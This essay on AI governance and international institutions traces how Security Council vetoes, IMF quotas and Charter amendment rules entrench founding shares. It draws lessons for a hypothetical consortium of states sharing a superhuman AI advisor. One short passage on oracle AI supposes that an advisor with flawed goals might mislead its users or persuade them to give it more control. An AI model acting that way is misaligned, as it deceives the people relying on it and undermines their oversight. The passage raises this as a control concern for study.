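# Can founding members' voting shares be changed later? Security Council and IMF reform as lessons for a shared AI advisor

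## What is a founding share, and why would it matter for a shared AI advisor?

A founding share is the set of seats, votes or vetoes that a member receives when states create an international institution. Founders tend to divide these according to who has power and money at the time, and they write the division into a treaty, along with a procedure for changing it. That procedure often requires the consent of the members the division favours. The votes may then stay the same over the following decades while wealth and military strength shift between countries.

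The best-known cases are the United Nations (UN) Security Council and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), both of which date from the end of the Second World War. In the Stanford News interview *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, the political scientist Phillip Lipscy describes a "World War II effect". The Council's permanent members are essentially the major Allied powers of that war, and the defeated Axis powers are still underrepresented in IMF votes and in the leadership of major organisations. Lipscy adds that the Council gained some non-permanent members in 1965 and that the IMF has redistributed votes several times.

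States that jointly owned a very capable AI system would face the same problem, because they would have to divide control of it at the start and live with that division afterwards. No such group of states exists, so the claims about one below are based on precedent.

### The Security Council

The Security Council is the UN's main body for dealing with crises. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Security Council*, it can place binding obligations on all 193 member states, impose sanctions and authorise the use of force. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States permanently hold five of its fifteen seats. The General Assembly, where every UN member sits, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. The Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Key facts about the Security Council* lists five elected seats for African and Asian states, two for Latin American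 and Caribbean states, two for Western European and other states, and one for Eastern European states.

Each Security Council member has one vote, and a decision needs nine. Except on procedural matters, any permanent member can veto a resolution by voting against it, regardless of its support. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, and the text then passes if it has nine votes. According to the United Nations' *Voting System*, the five permanent members received the veto because they had played key roles in establishing the organisation and would continue to play important roles in keeping the peace. The second reason was a prediction, and the Charter, the UN's founding treaty, sets no date for reviewing it.

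Two votes on 30 October 2026 show how this rule works. The Council was deciding the future of its peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco annexed in 1975 and for which the Polisario Front seeks independence. A US draft would have backed Moroccan sovereignty and closed the mission at the end of April 2027. *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that it won eleven votes. That was two more than it needed, but the draft failed because Russia voted against it. Russia then proposed extending the mission for a year. Lederer (2026) reports in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that this draft got three votes in favour and one against, with eleven abstentions. That was too few to pass, so the United States did not need to use its veto.

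The privilege extends beyond resolutions on war and peace to the choice of UN secretary-general. In an October 2026 straw poll, none of the seven candidates had the support of all five permanent members, according to ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026).

### The International Monetary Fund

The IMF grew out of a conference of 44 nations at Bretton Woods and now has 191 members, according to Nation Thailand's *Road to Bangkok 2026*. It lends to countries with balance-of-payments problems, meaning they cannot earn or borrow enough foreign currency to pay for their imports and service their foreign debts. In its 2025 financial year it provided $63 billion to 20 countries, according to the *International Monetary Fund Annual Report 2025*.

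Each IMF member has a quota, a financial subscription that broadly reflects its position in the world economy (IMF, 2023). The quota determines most of a member's votes and how much it may borrow. A country can normally borrow up to twice its quota from the Fund's main account in a year, and up to six times its quota overall (IMF, *Lending*). A government that argues for a larger quota is therefore asking for both more influence and a larger credit line.

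Linking IMF votes to money does not necessarily keep them up to date. Members cannot simply buy more votes when they grow richer, because any change in quotas needs 85 percent of the total voting power. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026), a working paper from the World Inequality Lab, puts high-income countries' share of IMF votes at 70 percent. It also estimates that voting power costs low-income countries 26 times as much, relative to the size of their economies.

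### When a founding share becomes entrenched

A founding share is entrenched, in the sense used here, if it persists after the reasons for it have changed because its holder can block revision. An old share is not necessarily entrenched, since its holder may still be as strong as it was at the founding, or the other members may be content. To call a share entrenched, one has to show both that the reasons for it have gone and that reform failed because the holder did not consent. Reform can fail for other reasons. For example, its supporters may be unable to agree on a plan, in which case the holder never has to refuse anything.

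Members may also keep an arrangement that none of them much likes. In a 1988 article on European integration, Scharpf called this the "joint-decision trap". Member governments kept joint arrangements that produced poor policy because they thought it would be worse to give the centre more power or to break up. This looks much like entrenchment from outside, but it needs a different remedy, because weakening one member's veto does little when no member prefers the available alternatives.

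In *Renegotiating the World Order*, Lipscy observes that some institutions change quickly to accommodate dissatisfied members, some decline or collapse as members leave, and others resist change yet remain robust. The Security Council, with its permanent seats, has so far belonged to the last group.

*How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, from the political science blog The Loop, offers one explanation for why weaker states sign such founding agreements. It argues that powerful states lead the creation of international organisations and shape how they operate, for instance through weighted votes, but write legal safeguards into the founding contract to win weaker states' support. If this is right, rules that are hard to change give small members some protection too, so both small and powerful members would resist a proposal to loosen them.

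### What a shared AI advisor would be

A superhuman advisor is a hypothetical AI that answers questions better than any human expert and does not act on its own. Researchers also call it an oracle, a name the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*. The standard treatment, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), defines an oracle as "an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions".

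The definition restricts what the system can do directly, but its influence could still be very large because people act on its answers. An oracle with flawed goals might mislead its users or persuade them to give it more control, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom regard even this narrow kind of AI as a considerable challenge to control. This safety problem is distinct from the problem of dividing votes, but they overlap because somebody has to decide which questions are too dangerous to ask.

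An advisor consortium is a hypothetical group of states that jointly owns and governs a superhuman advisor. Its members would have to vote on at least the following matters.

- Who may ask. The members could limit access to governments or open it to companies and universities, and they would need to ration the system's time if demand exceeded it.
- Which questions the system refuses. A question about how a virus spreads may serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme, and members would draw the line in different places.
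- Who sees the answers. These could go to the member that asked, to all members or to the public.
- Who may join, and with how many votes. Each new member's votes reduce the percentage that every existing member holds.

Suppose a member asks for a list of exploitable faults in the software that runs another member's power stations. If only the asker sees the answer, it can use the faults to attack the stations. If every member sees it, the owner can repair the faults, but any other member can exploit them until it does. Should the owner have a vote on whether the question is allowed? The UN Charter has a limited rule of this kind in Article 27, which requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on settling that dispute peacefully. A consortium would need to decide whether to adopt a similar rule and how broadly to apply it.

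Founders would probably assign votes by what each state brought at the start, such as money, computer chips, electricity or skilled engineers. A state that contributed little at first might contribute a great deal ten years later. If it had no way to gain votes, other states would still decide what it could ask the advisor and what it could read. That is why it makes sense to think about founding shares before there is anything to share out, when no state yet has a position to defend.

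### Share, threshold and default

Three features of an institution's rules determine whether a founding share can change: the share itself, the amendment threshold, and the default outcome. The amendment threshold is the majority needed to change the founding rules, plus the consent of any members the rules name. The default outcome is what applies if members fail to agree on a change. Debate about reform tends to focus on the share, which is the most visible of the three, but the same share can be secure or easy to change depending on the other two.

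Suppose a club has ten members and needs 85 percent of the votes to change its rules. Member A has 20 percent, because it paid 20 percent of the costs when the club began. The other nine split the remaining 80 percent equally, at about 8.9 percent each. Years later A pays only 10 percent of the costs, and the others propose to cut its votes to match.

All nine vote in favour, but together they have only 80 percent, which is five points short, so A keeps its votes. No other member could have blocked the amendment alone, because the remaining members would still have about 91 percent. Two small members together could have, because the rest would have only 82.2 percent. An amendment therefore needs A and at least eight of the other nine.

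Now suppose A gives up four points as a concession, keeping 16 percent. The other nine members then hold 84 percent, one point short of the 85 they need, so A can still block a change despite losing a fifth of its votes. The others can reach 85 without A only if its share falls to 15 percent. A reform can therefore move a sizable number of votes without changing who can block the next one.

A would also have to agree to lower the threshold, because the threshold is one of the club's rules and changing it takes 85 percent. If the threshold were 80 percent, the other nine members could outvote A whenever they were unanimous.

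The default outcome favours A, because the old shares continue if the amendment fails and A loses nothing by refusing. Suppose the founders had kept the same shares and the same 85 percent threshold, but had added a rule that the shares lapse after ten years and every member then has an equal vote, unless the members agree on something else. As the date approached, A would have to assemble 85 percent of the vote to keep its 20 percent, and any two small members could stop it.

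Founders could also choose a harsher default, under which the whole arrangement ends unless members renew it. The Western Sahara mission worked this way. Its mandate expired on 31 October 2026, a day after two drafts that would have extended it by at least six months failed, and it ceased operations on 1 November. ABC News' *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026) reports that Morocco's royal palace welcomed the outcome, while the Polisario Front called it unacceptable and Algeria, which supports the Front, regretted it. An expiry date puts pressure on members to agree, but mostly on those who would miss the institution most.

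The permanent seats on the Council have the opposite default. They continue even if nobody agrees to anything, so the five permanent members lose nothing while reform talks go on. In September 2008 the General Assembly decided to open negotiations among governments on reforming the Council's membership. The United Nations' *Reform of the Security Council* shows that the Assembly has renewed these talks session after session since then, with six rounds of meetings between January and June 2026.

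### How well the analogies fit

The Security Council and the IMF are useful analogies for an advisor consortium only if they resemble it in the respects that matter. Lipscy's work suggests looking first at how much competition each institution faces. In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015), he argues that change depends on the policy area in which an institution operates. Where an institution has few competitors, dissatisfied members have poor outside options, such as joining or founding a rival, so those who hold the votes can ignore them. Where competition is severe, the institution soon reflects shifts in its members' power. Lipscy tested this by comparing the IMF with the World Bank, which has the same members, so differences in membership could not explain why the two had changed differently.

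For a consortium, the argument's prediction depends on whether other groups of states could build comparable advisors. If they could, a member with too few votes could threaten to leave, and the others would have reason to give it more. If one consortium had the only such system, the threat would be empty. Which case would hold depends on how much an advisor costs to build and how quickly rivals could catch up, and nobody can yet say much about either.

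A shared AI advisor also differs from the IMF in what it provides. The IMF lends money and gets it back, so it can often reverse a bad decision about who may borrow, but a member cannot return an answer it has read. If the founding votes let some states see answers that others could not, correcting the votes later would give the excluded states access from then on but would not undo what the others had already learned.

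## What locks the Security Council's permanent seats?

Three articles of the UN Charter keep the permanent seats as they are. Article 23 names the countries that hold them, Article 27 gives each a veto, and Article 108 requires the consent of all five to any amendment, including one to Article 108 itself.

### How the three articles work

Article 23 fixes the size of the Council and lists its permanent members by name. It gives no criterion for holding a permanent seat, such as population, military strength or payments to the UN budget. A country therefore cannot gain or lose a permanent seat just by becoming stronger or weaker. The list still includes "the Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics", although neither now sits on the Council.

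Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for all non-procedural decisions. Taken literally, this could mean that all five have to vote yes. In 1955, Iraq's delegate was still asking whether an abstention counted as a concurring vote (UN General Assembly, *543rd Plenary Meeting*, 1955). The Council settled the matter in practice by treating only a vote against as a veto. James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, calls this reading far from obvious and describes how it mattered in 1950, when the other members passed resolutions on the Korean War while the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council because Communist China had no seat.

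Article 108 leaves less room for interpretation. In the text published by the United Nations, an amendment has to pass two stages.

1. Two thirds of the members of the General Assembly vote for it, which now means 129 of 193. The article counts all members and not just those voting, so a state that abstains or stays away has the same effect as one that votes against. Nobody has a veto at this stage.
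2. Two thirds of the UN's members, again 129, ratify it under their own constitutional rules. All five permanent members must be among them.

At the second stage, a permanent member can block an amendment simply by not ratifying it, and the article sets no deadline. Domestic politics can also prevent a government from ratifying an amendment it supports. In March 1920, a majority of the US Senate voted to join the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, but the treaty needed two thirds. The same threshold applies to Charter amendments, so a little over a third of US senators could stop one that every other UN member had ratified.

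### Why smaller states accepted this in 1945

The League had given a veto to every state represented at a meeting, with a few exceptions such as procedural questions. James counts up to 15 vetoes in its Council and 58 in its Assembly. The governments that planned the UN decided this was too many. Their draft, which delegates took up at San Francisco in April 1945, reserved the veto for the great powers, taking away a power that smaller states had held in the League.

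Delegates from those states argued that the draft contradicted the wartime declarations on the sovereign equality of nations. Australia's H. V. Evatt, one of the most active critics, proposed requiring three vetoes to defeat a motion. He could accept a veto over military action, since the great powers would do most of the fighting, but objected to "a veto on a talking match". *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable home from the Australian delegation, reported that New Zealand had asked the sponsoring governments to explain exactly which decisions the veto covered, but only Britain responded.

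The great powers answered that without the veto there would be no United Nations. Senator Tom Connally, a member of the US delegation, told the critics that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up a copy of the draft in front of them. On another occasion he said that the United States could simply form an alliance with Britain and Russia. The smaller states had no alternative to the United Nations comparable to such an alliance.

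France had meanwhile changed sides. Before the conference, it had signalled that it would not take a permanent seat, and it had at times championed the smaller countries. Once French leaders accepted that others would have a veto, they wanted one too, partly to keep the Council out of France's colonial affairs. On 20 June the responsible committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. Ten years later, Iraq's delegate, who had been at San Francisco, told the UN General Assembly that most states at the conference had opposed the veto but had faced a choice of "either the veto or no United Nations".

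The threat seems to have been at least partly genuine. Harry Truman, the US president at the time, later wrote that the Senate would not have approved any arrangement without a veto. The Soviet Union had strong reason to insist on a veto because it could count on few friends in the Council. James concludes that the organisation could not have existed without vetoes for the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, but that the total of five was negotiable. Britain pressed for France as a counterweight to the Soviet Union in Europe, the United States pressed for China as a counterweight in Asia, and President Roosevelt for a time wanted to consider Brazil. If James is right, the founders' argument justified vetoes for some of the permanent members listed in Article 23, but not all of them.

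The same argument helps explain Article 108. A veto over Council decisions would have been worth little to the great powers if two thirds of the members could later have removed it by amendment.

The smaller states won one point on the veto. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had claimed on 1 June that a permanent member should be able to veto even the discussion of a dispute. Stalin dropped the claim five days later, when the American envoy Harry Hopkins raised it in Moscow. As a result, no permanent member can stop the UN from discussing a conflict, even one it is involved in. The smaller states also won the promise of a chance to review the Charter.

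### The review conference that never met

US State Department minutes of a private meeting of the five powers describe a Canadian amendment requiring members to call a conference within five to ten years. At the meeting, an American adviser, Mr Armstrong, asked whether the Soviet government was prepared to consider concessions.

The Charter's final provision, Article 109(3), was weaker. If no review conference had met before the General Assembly's tenth annual session, a proposal to call one would automatically go on that session's agenda. The conference would then need approval from a simple majority of the Assembly, rather than the usual two thirds, and from any seven of the Council's eleven members. No permanent member could therefore veto the conference, but each could still block its results, because Article 109 requires all five to ratify any recommended change before it takes effect.

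The tenth session came in 1955. The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, a confidential brief for the American delegation, reported that no substantial number of states strongly wanted a conference. The United States wanted a decision in principle to hold one, with no date set. It did not want the conference held before 1957 because 1956 was an election year. Outside the Soviet bloc, Britain and France were the most strongly opposed to deciding that year. Reluctance extended well beyond the permanent members to Scandinavian, Commonwealth and neutral governments, partly because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse ratification and partly because a failed conference might make the Cold War worse.

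Denmark's delegate told the UN General Assembly that there was no point in proposing to abolish the veto because no permanent member would support it. The delegate added that members could not expect to remove the veto and keep the rule of one vote per country, and that trying to weight votes would start a new quarrel.

In November 1955 the Assembly decided to hold a review conference at a suitable time and set up a committee to choose the date. The Security Council concurred in *Security Council resolution 110* (1955), by nine votes to one with one abstention. The committee never chose a date. In August 1963 it found that international circumstances were still not favourable, and in December Indonesia's delegate complained that the review was eight years overdue, according to the UN General Assembly's *1285th Plenary Meeting* (1963). Four years later the Soviet representative on the committee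 saw no justification for a review. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967) recommended only that the committee continue.

No conference to review the UN Charter has met under Article 109. Members amended the article in 1968, but only to raise the number of Council votes needed to call a conference from seven to nine. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* explains that this changed only the first paragraph. The third paragraph still refers to a General Assembly session that ended more than seventy years ago.

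The permanent members' veto over the results discouraged the review, and so did the founders' wording of Article 109(3). The article guaranteed a vote on whether to hold a conference but attached no consequence to delay. The Assembly voted yes without setting a date, so the old Charter stayed in force while the committee waited.

### The enlargement of 1963 to 1965

By 1963, decolonisation had made African and Asian states more than half of the UN's members, but they held very few of the Security Council's six elected seats. With Latin American support, they proposed raising the number of elected seats from six to ten and the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. Five of the ten seats would go to Africa and Asia. The proposal did not change the permanent seats or the veto.

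The Assembly adopted the amendment on 17 December 1963 by 97 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions. Only one of the five permanent members voted in favour, yet all five had ratified it by the end of August 1965. The votes in the table come from the UN General Assembly's roll call, and the dates come from the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*.

| Permanent member | Assembly vote, December 1963 | Ratification |
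|---|---|---|
| China (government in Taipei) | For | 2 August 1965 |
| France | Against | 24 August 1965 |
| Soviet Union | Against | 10 February 1965 |
| United Kingdom | Abstained | 4 June 1965 |
| United States | Abstained | 31 August 1965 |

The Soviet and French delegates both said they wanted African and Asian states to have more seats, but they asked the Assembly to postpone the vote. The Soviet Union regarded the Communist government in Beijing as the only lawful government of China, and argued that no amendment could be valid without Beijing's consent while that government remained outside the UN. France's delegate said a decision without unanimous support would not bring enlargement any closer.

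The sponsors refused. Ethiopia's delegate pointed out that they had already spent more than six weeks negotiating, and said under-represented states should at least be able to record their position. The delegate of the United Arab Republic (Egypt) argued that talks with the permanent members should come after the vote, when everyone knew what the membership wanted. This order suited Article 108, because no state has a veto at the voting stage. Each permanent member then had to decide whether to block a change that 97 states had supported. The resolution also asked members to ratify by September 1965, although Article 108 sets no deadline.

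The Soviet Union, one of the reluctant members, ratified partly because the legal objection had lost its force. Even before it regained China's seat, Beijing announced that it would not object to the amendments, according to a note in the United Nations treaty record. The Soviet Union continued to treat Taipei's ratification as worthless even after ratifying. Poland, Bulgaria and Romania, which had voted against the amendment alongside the Soviet Union, ratified in the five weeks before it did.

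The three Western powers' reasons for ratifying are less certain, because the treaty record gives only dates. Once Moscow had ratified, any Western power that refused would have put itself at odds with most of Africa and Asia and given the Soviet Union an easy victory. Bulgaria's delegate had predicted in 1963 that the Western powers would eventually ratify because they wanted to justify keeping Beijing out and to preserve the existing order.

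The permanent members also gave up little by accepting the change. Their share of the seats fell from five in eleven (45 percent) to five in fifteen (33 percent). Under the old rules, the six elected members alone could not reach the seven votes needed to pass a resolution. The ten elected members can now pass one even if all five permanent members abstain. But each permanent member kept its veto, just as member A in the earlier club example gave up votes without losing its power to block.

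All five permanent members have ratified other Charter amendments, including the 1968 change to Article 109 and one in force since 1973 that doubled the UN's Economic and Social Council from 27 members to 54.

### New governments in old seats

Two permanent seats have changed hands without an amendment to the UN Charter. The Republic of China's government lost the Chinese civil war and withdrew to Taiwan in 1949, but it kept China's place at the UN for another 22 years. In October 1971 the General Assembly voted to recognise the representatives of the People's Republic as the only lawful representatives of China. The United States voted against this but could not block it, because no state has a veto in the Assembly.

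The Assembly could act alone because the winning side held that the seat had always belonged to China and that the only question was which government represented China. It did not present the People's Republic as a new member. Delegates had used this language for years, as in the 1963 debate, when the Soviet, Albanian and Indonesian speakers all referred to restoring Beijing's rights.

The Soviet seat changed hands with even less formality. As the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Russia, with the support of other former Soviet republics, informed the UN secretary-general that it was continuing the Soviet membership, and no vote took place. James dates Russia's occupation of the seat to 1992 and notes that Russia's actions in Georgia and Ukraine have since revived the dispute over its right to the seat.

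These cases show that a permanent seat can be more secure than the government that holds it. Taipei could not use its Security Council veto to stop the General Assembly from deciding who represented China. But a government can gain a seat this way only if it can claim to represent, or to continue, a state already listed as a permanent member. Japan or India could not plausibly claim to be the continuation of Britain. The number of vetoes also stayed at five in both 1971 and 1991.

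### Why new permanent seats are different

Adding a permanent seat would require the Article 108 procedure, as adding elected seats did in 1965, but the existing permanent members would lose more. They would have to share a status that only five countries have. If the new member also received a veto, it could block proposals from any of the five.

UN members have debated new permanent seats since 1993, and several rival plans are now before them. The General Assembly has never adopted an amendment to create one, so no permanent member has had to decide whether to ratify it. The five permanent members' statements about reform don't reliably predict what they would decide. France and the Soviet Union both voted against the 1963 enlargement, then ratified it within 21 months. But that enlargement left every veto intact, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat new permanent seats.

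## What do the rival plans for enlarging the Security Council ask for?

Three groups of states have rival plans for enlarging the Security Council, and each put a draft resolution before the General Assembly in July 2005. The G4 (Brazil, Germany, India and Japan) wants six new permanent seats. African states also want six, two of them for Africa, and insist that the new permanent members have the veto. Uniting for Consensus, a group of twelve countries led by Italy, wants more elected seats and no new permanent ones. All three groups have since updated their plans, but the numbers of seats they ask for have changed very little.

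### The G4 plan

The G4 submitted its draft with 23 other states, including France, which already has a permanent seat. The draft, the United Nations' *Security Council reform* (2005), would enlarge the Council from 15 members to 25. Africa and Asia would each gain two permanent seats, and Latin America and the Caribbean would gain one. Western European and Other States, a UN regional group that includes Canada and Australia, would also gain one. Africa, Asia, Eastern Europe, and Latin America and the Caribbean would each gain one elected seat. A decision would need 14 of the 25 votes.

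Under the draft, the Assembly would elect the six new permanent members. States would have a week after the Assembly adopted the resolution to put themselves forward, and the Assembly would choose among them by secret ballot within twelve weeks. Each winner would need the votes of two thirds of all UN members, with further rounds until six states had reached that number. The Assembly would vote on amending the Charter only after this election, so the amendment could name the winners, as Article 23 names the present five.

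The four countries support each other's candidacies. According to IANS's *G4 presses for early action on UNSC reform* (2026), India and Japan would take the Asian seats, Brazil the Latin American one and Germany the Western European one. The group does not seek the remaining two seats, which are for Africa.

India presented the current version at UN talks in January 2026. According to the United Nations' *Intergovernmental negotiations on the question of equitable representation* (2026), the G4 now proposes 25 or 26 seats. The six permanent seats have the same regional distribution as in 2005, and the optional 26th seat would be a second new elected seat for Africa. The group also wants room for small island states among the elected members and opposes reserving seats for religious groups. The total was still 25 in the March 2024 version, summarised in CSIS's *Africa's Design for a Reformed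 UN Security Council*, so it has changed by at most one seat since 2005.

### The African plan

African states agreed on a common position in the 2005 Ezulwini Consensus, which the African Union (AU) endorsed the same year in the Sirte Declaration. They want two permanent seats for Africa, with all the privileges of current permanent members, including the veto, and five elected seats, two more than Africa has now. The AU would choose the countries to fill these seats, and they would act in its name.

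In July 2005, 43 African states turned this into a draft resolution, which the United Nations published on 18 July. It would have enlarged the Council to 26 members by adding six permanent seats, in the same regions as the G4's, and five elected seats, two of them for Africa. The new permanent members would have had the veto from the start, but the draft contains no procedure for choosing them.

The African Model of 2026 is more detailed. The AU's lead committee on the subject, made up of ten African heads of state, produced it at a retreat in Freetown in April 2025, according to State House Sierra Leone's *Sierra Leone's President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Renewed Unity And Action*. African leaders endorsed it in February 2026, and Sierra Leone presented it at the UN talks on 20 April. *India's Statement in the IGN meeting on Security Council reforms* (George, 2026) puts the model's total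 at 26 members, the same as in 2005. Africa would still have two permanent and five elected seats. The AU would choose the countries and submit them to the General Assembly for election, a step that the 2005 draft resolution did not mention. According to a United Nations transcript, speakers at the 20 April meeting also welcomed proposals on the Council's everyday work, such as regular consultation with countries that send peacekeepers.

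The AU has not said which two countries would hold the permanent seats. In *Keynote Address on the United Nations Security Council Reform*, Adeoye, the AU's commissioner for political affairs, reports that all 55 members have endorsed the model and that the common position rules out discussing names for now. This keeps the coalition together, but nobody can yet judge the plan by which countries would get the seats.

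### The Uniting for Consensus plan

Uniting for Consensus also proposed 25 seats in 2005, but all ten new ones would be elected. The United Nations' *Reform des Sicherheitsrats* (2005), the German text of the draft, gives the twenty elected members two-year terms and allows them to stand again immediately if their regional group agrees. Under the present Charter, a member leaving an elected seat cannot be re-elected immediately. A decision would need 15 of 25 votes, the same 60 percent as today's 9 of 15.

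Canada, which introduced the draft, used Africa to show how a region could use this freedom. African states would have six seats, and they could keep re-electing the same two countries for as long as they liked while rotating the other four. At the United Nations' *115th plenary meeting* (2005), Canada said it was "unwise to lock into place arrangements that may reflect today's circumstances", because the changes that made reform desirable would continue.

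Uniting for Consensus still consists of the same twelve states, and in September 2026 they again rejected new permanent seats, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan among 12 countries opposing new permanent UN Security Council seats* (2026). The length of the terms it proposes has changed. In 2014, the group supported "a new category of membership" with longer terms and immediate re-election, according to one of its brochures. Its January 2026 proposal has terms of three to five years and a Council of up to 27 members. The group now says these seats would not form a third category. It also puts more weight on re-election by the whole UN membership than on the regional groups, and it is willing to negotiate the conditions.

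### Where the seats would go

The table counts each permanent seat in its holder's region, so China's seat is in Asia-Pacific, Russia's is in Eastern Europe, and those of France, the United Kingdom and the United States are in the Western group. The brackets show permanent seats first, then elected ones. The last two columns use the 2005 drafts because they give a full regional breakdown. The African Model keeps the 2005 total and Africa's seven seats. In January 2026, Uniting for Consensus gave only a maximum size for the Council.

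| Region | Today | G4 (2026) | African states (2005) | Uniting for Consensus (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 (0 + 3) | 6 or 7 (2 + 4 or 5) | 7 (2 + 5) | 6 (0 + 6) |
| Asia-Pacific | 3 (1 + 2) | 6 (3 + 3) | 6 (3 + 3) | 6 (1 + 5) |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 2 (0 + 2) | 4 (1 + 3) | 4 (1 + 3) | 4 (0 + 4) |
| Western Europe and others | 5 (3 + 2) | 6 (4 + 2) | 6 (4 + 2) | 6 (3 + 3) |
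| Eastern Europe | 2 (1 + 1) | 3 (1 + 2) | 3 (1 + 2) | 3 (1 + 2) |
| Total | 15 (5 + 10) | 25 or 26 (11 + 14 or 15) | 26 (11 + 15) | 25 (5 + 20) |

The plans differ little on how many seats each region should have. The G4's 25-seat version gives each region the same total as the Uniting for Consensus draft does, and its 26-seat version matches the African draft seat for seat. The groups disagree about who should hold the seats, for how long and with what powers.

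A fourth plan, from a group of developing countries called L.69, goes slightly further. It would enlarge the Council to 27 members by adding six permanent and six elected seats, and would have one elected seat rotate among small island states.

### What each plan would give Africa

Africa has 28 percent of the UN's members (54 of 193) and 20 percent of the Council's seats (three of fifteen). Six seats out of 25 would give it 24 percent, and seven out of 26 would give it 27 percent, the closest a 26-member Council can come to Africa's share of UN membership. On the 27-member Council that Uniting for Consensus would now accept, seven seats would give Africa 26 percent and eight would give it 30 percent.

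Africa's shortfall comes entirely from the permanent seats. It has three of the ten elected seats, slightly more than its share of UN members, but none of the five permanent ones. Under the G4 and African plans, it would have two of eleven permanent seats, or 18 percent.

These percentages don't show how often each African country would serve. If all 54 took equal turns in today's three seats, each would serve two years in every 36. With the six elected seats in the Uniting for Consensus draft, each would serve two years in every 18. If African states instead used Canada's suggestion and kept two countries on continuously, the other 52 would share the remaining four seats and each serve two years in every 26. Under the African plan, two countries would serve permanently and the other 52 would share five seats, each serving two years in about every 21. Most African countries would therefore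 serve more often under the African plan than under Canada's suggestion, but slightly less often than under full rotation of the six seats.

### Should new permanent members have the veto?

African states say they would prefer to abolish the veto, but as long as it exists, they want every permanent member to have it. Kenya's delegate told the April 2026 meeting that this demand was a refusal of second-class membership, not support for the veto. A permanent member without a veto could take part in every negotiation but, unlike the present five, could not block a resolution directed against it.

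The G4 also wants equal status in principle but has offered to wait for the veto. The Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN (2005) wrote in a March 2005 summary of the group's position that the veto should not stand in the way of reform. Under the draft resolution that followed, the new permanent members would not use a veto until a review held fifteen years after the amendments took effect had decided whether they should have one. LatestLY reports that Brazil renewed this offer for the G4 in April 2026 and that India agreed.

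On 26 October 2026 India's permanent representative, P. Harish, said that all permanent members of a reformed Council must have the veto for as long as the veto exists, and rejected "second class" categories of member. IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026) reports that these categories included permanent members without a veto and members with longer terms. Harish also argued that adding long-term members without a veto would leave the five existing permanent members in control of decisions, according to Daily Pioneer's *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be "second-class"* (2026).

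This argument counts against the G4's own offer, at least for the first fifteen years, when the Council would have five permanent members with a veto and six without. India can answer that a delay is different from a permanent lower rank. But the 2005 draft guaranteed only a decision on whether to extend the veto. If the review ended without agreement, the new members would still have no veto, and any of the five could keep it from them by refusing to ratify the necessary amendment. Adeoye similarly warns that plans without equal vetoes could leave Africa "permanently represented but never equal".

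Uniting for Consensus opposes any new vetoes. Its members want to abolish the veto eventually and, until then, limit its use in cases of mass atrocity. Pakistan, a member of the group, says vetoes already paralyse the Council and "the problem cannot be the solution", according to the report reprinted as Pakistan Link's *'Privilege for None'* (2026). Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis'* (2026) reports that Pakistan repeated its opposition in the October debate.

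More vetoes could mean that fewer resolutions pass. Suppose each permanent member had a 5 percent chance of vetoing any given resolution, independently of the others. Then 77 percent of resolutions would avoid a veto with five veto holders (0.95⁵), and 57 percent would with eleven. The real effect would probably be smaller, because permanent members often object to the same resolutions, and it would depend on which countries joined. New vetoes cannot make it easier to pass a resolution, so the case for them has to rest on fairness between permanent members or on the value of being able to stop bad resolutions.

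### Would the new seats become entrenched?

Africa and Latin America have no permanent member, and adding only elected seats would not change that. New permanent seats would correct this imbalance, but they would also create a new group of founding shares. If Germany or Brazil became less important over the next forty years, it would keep its seat, as France and Britain have. Uniting for Consensus repeated this argument in February 2026, noting that the world had changed in the twenty years since the first drafts and would keep changing. Neither the G4 nor the African plan would settle claims such as the Arab Group's demand for its own permanent seat on behalf of 22 states.

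The veto affects how firmly the new seats would be entrenched. Article 108 does not distinguish old permanent members from new ones, so under the African plan a later attempt to rebalance the Council would need the consent of eleven particular states instead of five, and each new member could block any amendment removing its own seat. The G4's 2005 draft would have amended Article 108 to reflect that the new members did not yet have a veto, so apparently none of them could have blocked an amendment alone before the review. Their seats would still be hard to remove, since that would take another Charter amendment, but they would be less entrenched than the seats created in 1945.

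The G4 can also point to the review, which was to cover the whole situation created by the amendments, not only the veto. But the new seats would continue unless members agreed on something else, a weakness the Charter's own review provision shared.

African states are wary of even this much revision. At the talks on 20 February, according to the United Nations' *Intergovernmental negotiations on the question of equitable representation*, the African Group said it would listen to ideas for reviewing how the reform was working overall, but would not accept a review that reopened Africa's permanent seats or their veto. This position is understandable, since the existing five permanent members face no review, and a clause that applied only to newcomers would create another inequality. But the group is also asking for the same feature, permanent seats with vetoes exempt from review, that has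 made the present Council so hard to change.

The African plan may still be more flexible than the G4's in one respect. Its seats would belong to the region, and the AU would decide which countries filled them. If the AU could later replace one country with another, Africa's share would be fixed but no single African state's share would be. Speaking for Uniting for Consensus in April 2026, Ambassador Giorgio Marrapodi distinguished this collective approach from plans that serve national ambitions (Marrapodi, 2026, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Giorgio Marrapodi*). He then asked how the model would hold the occupants of permanent seats accountable if they never faced election. That question will matter more once the AU starts discussing which countries to choose.

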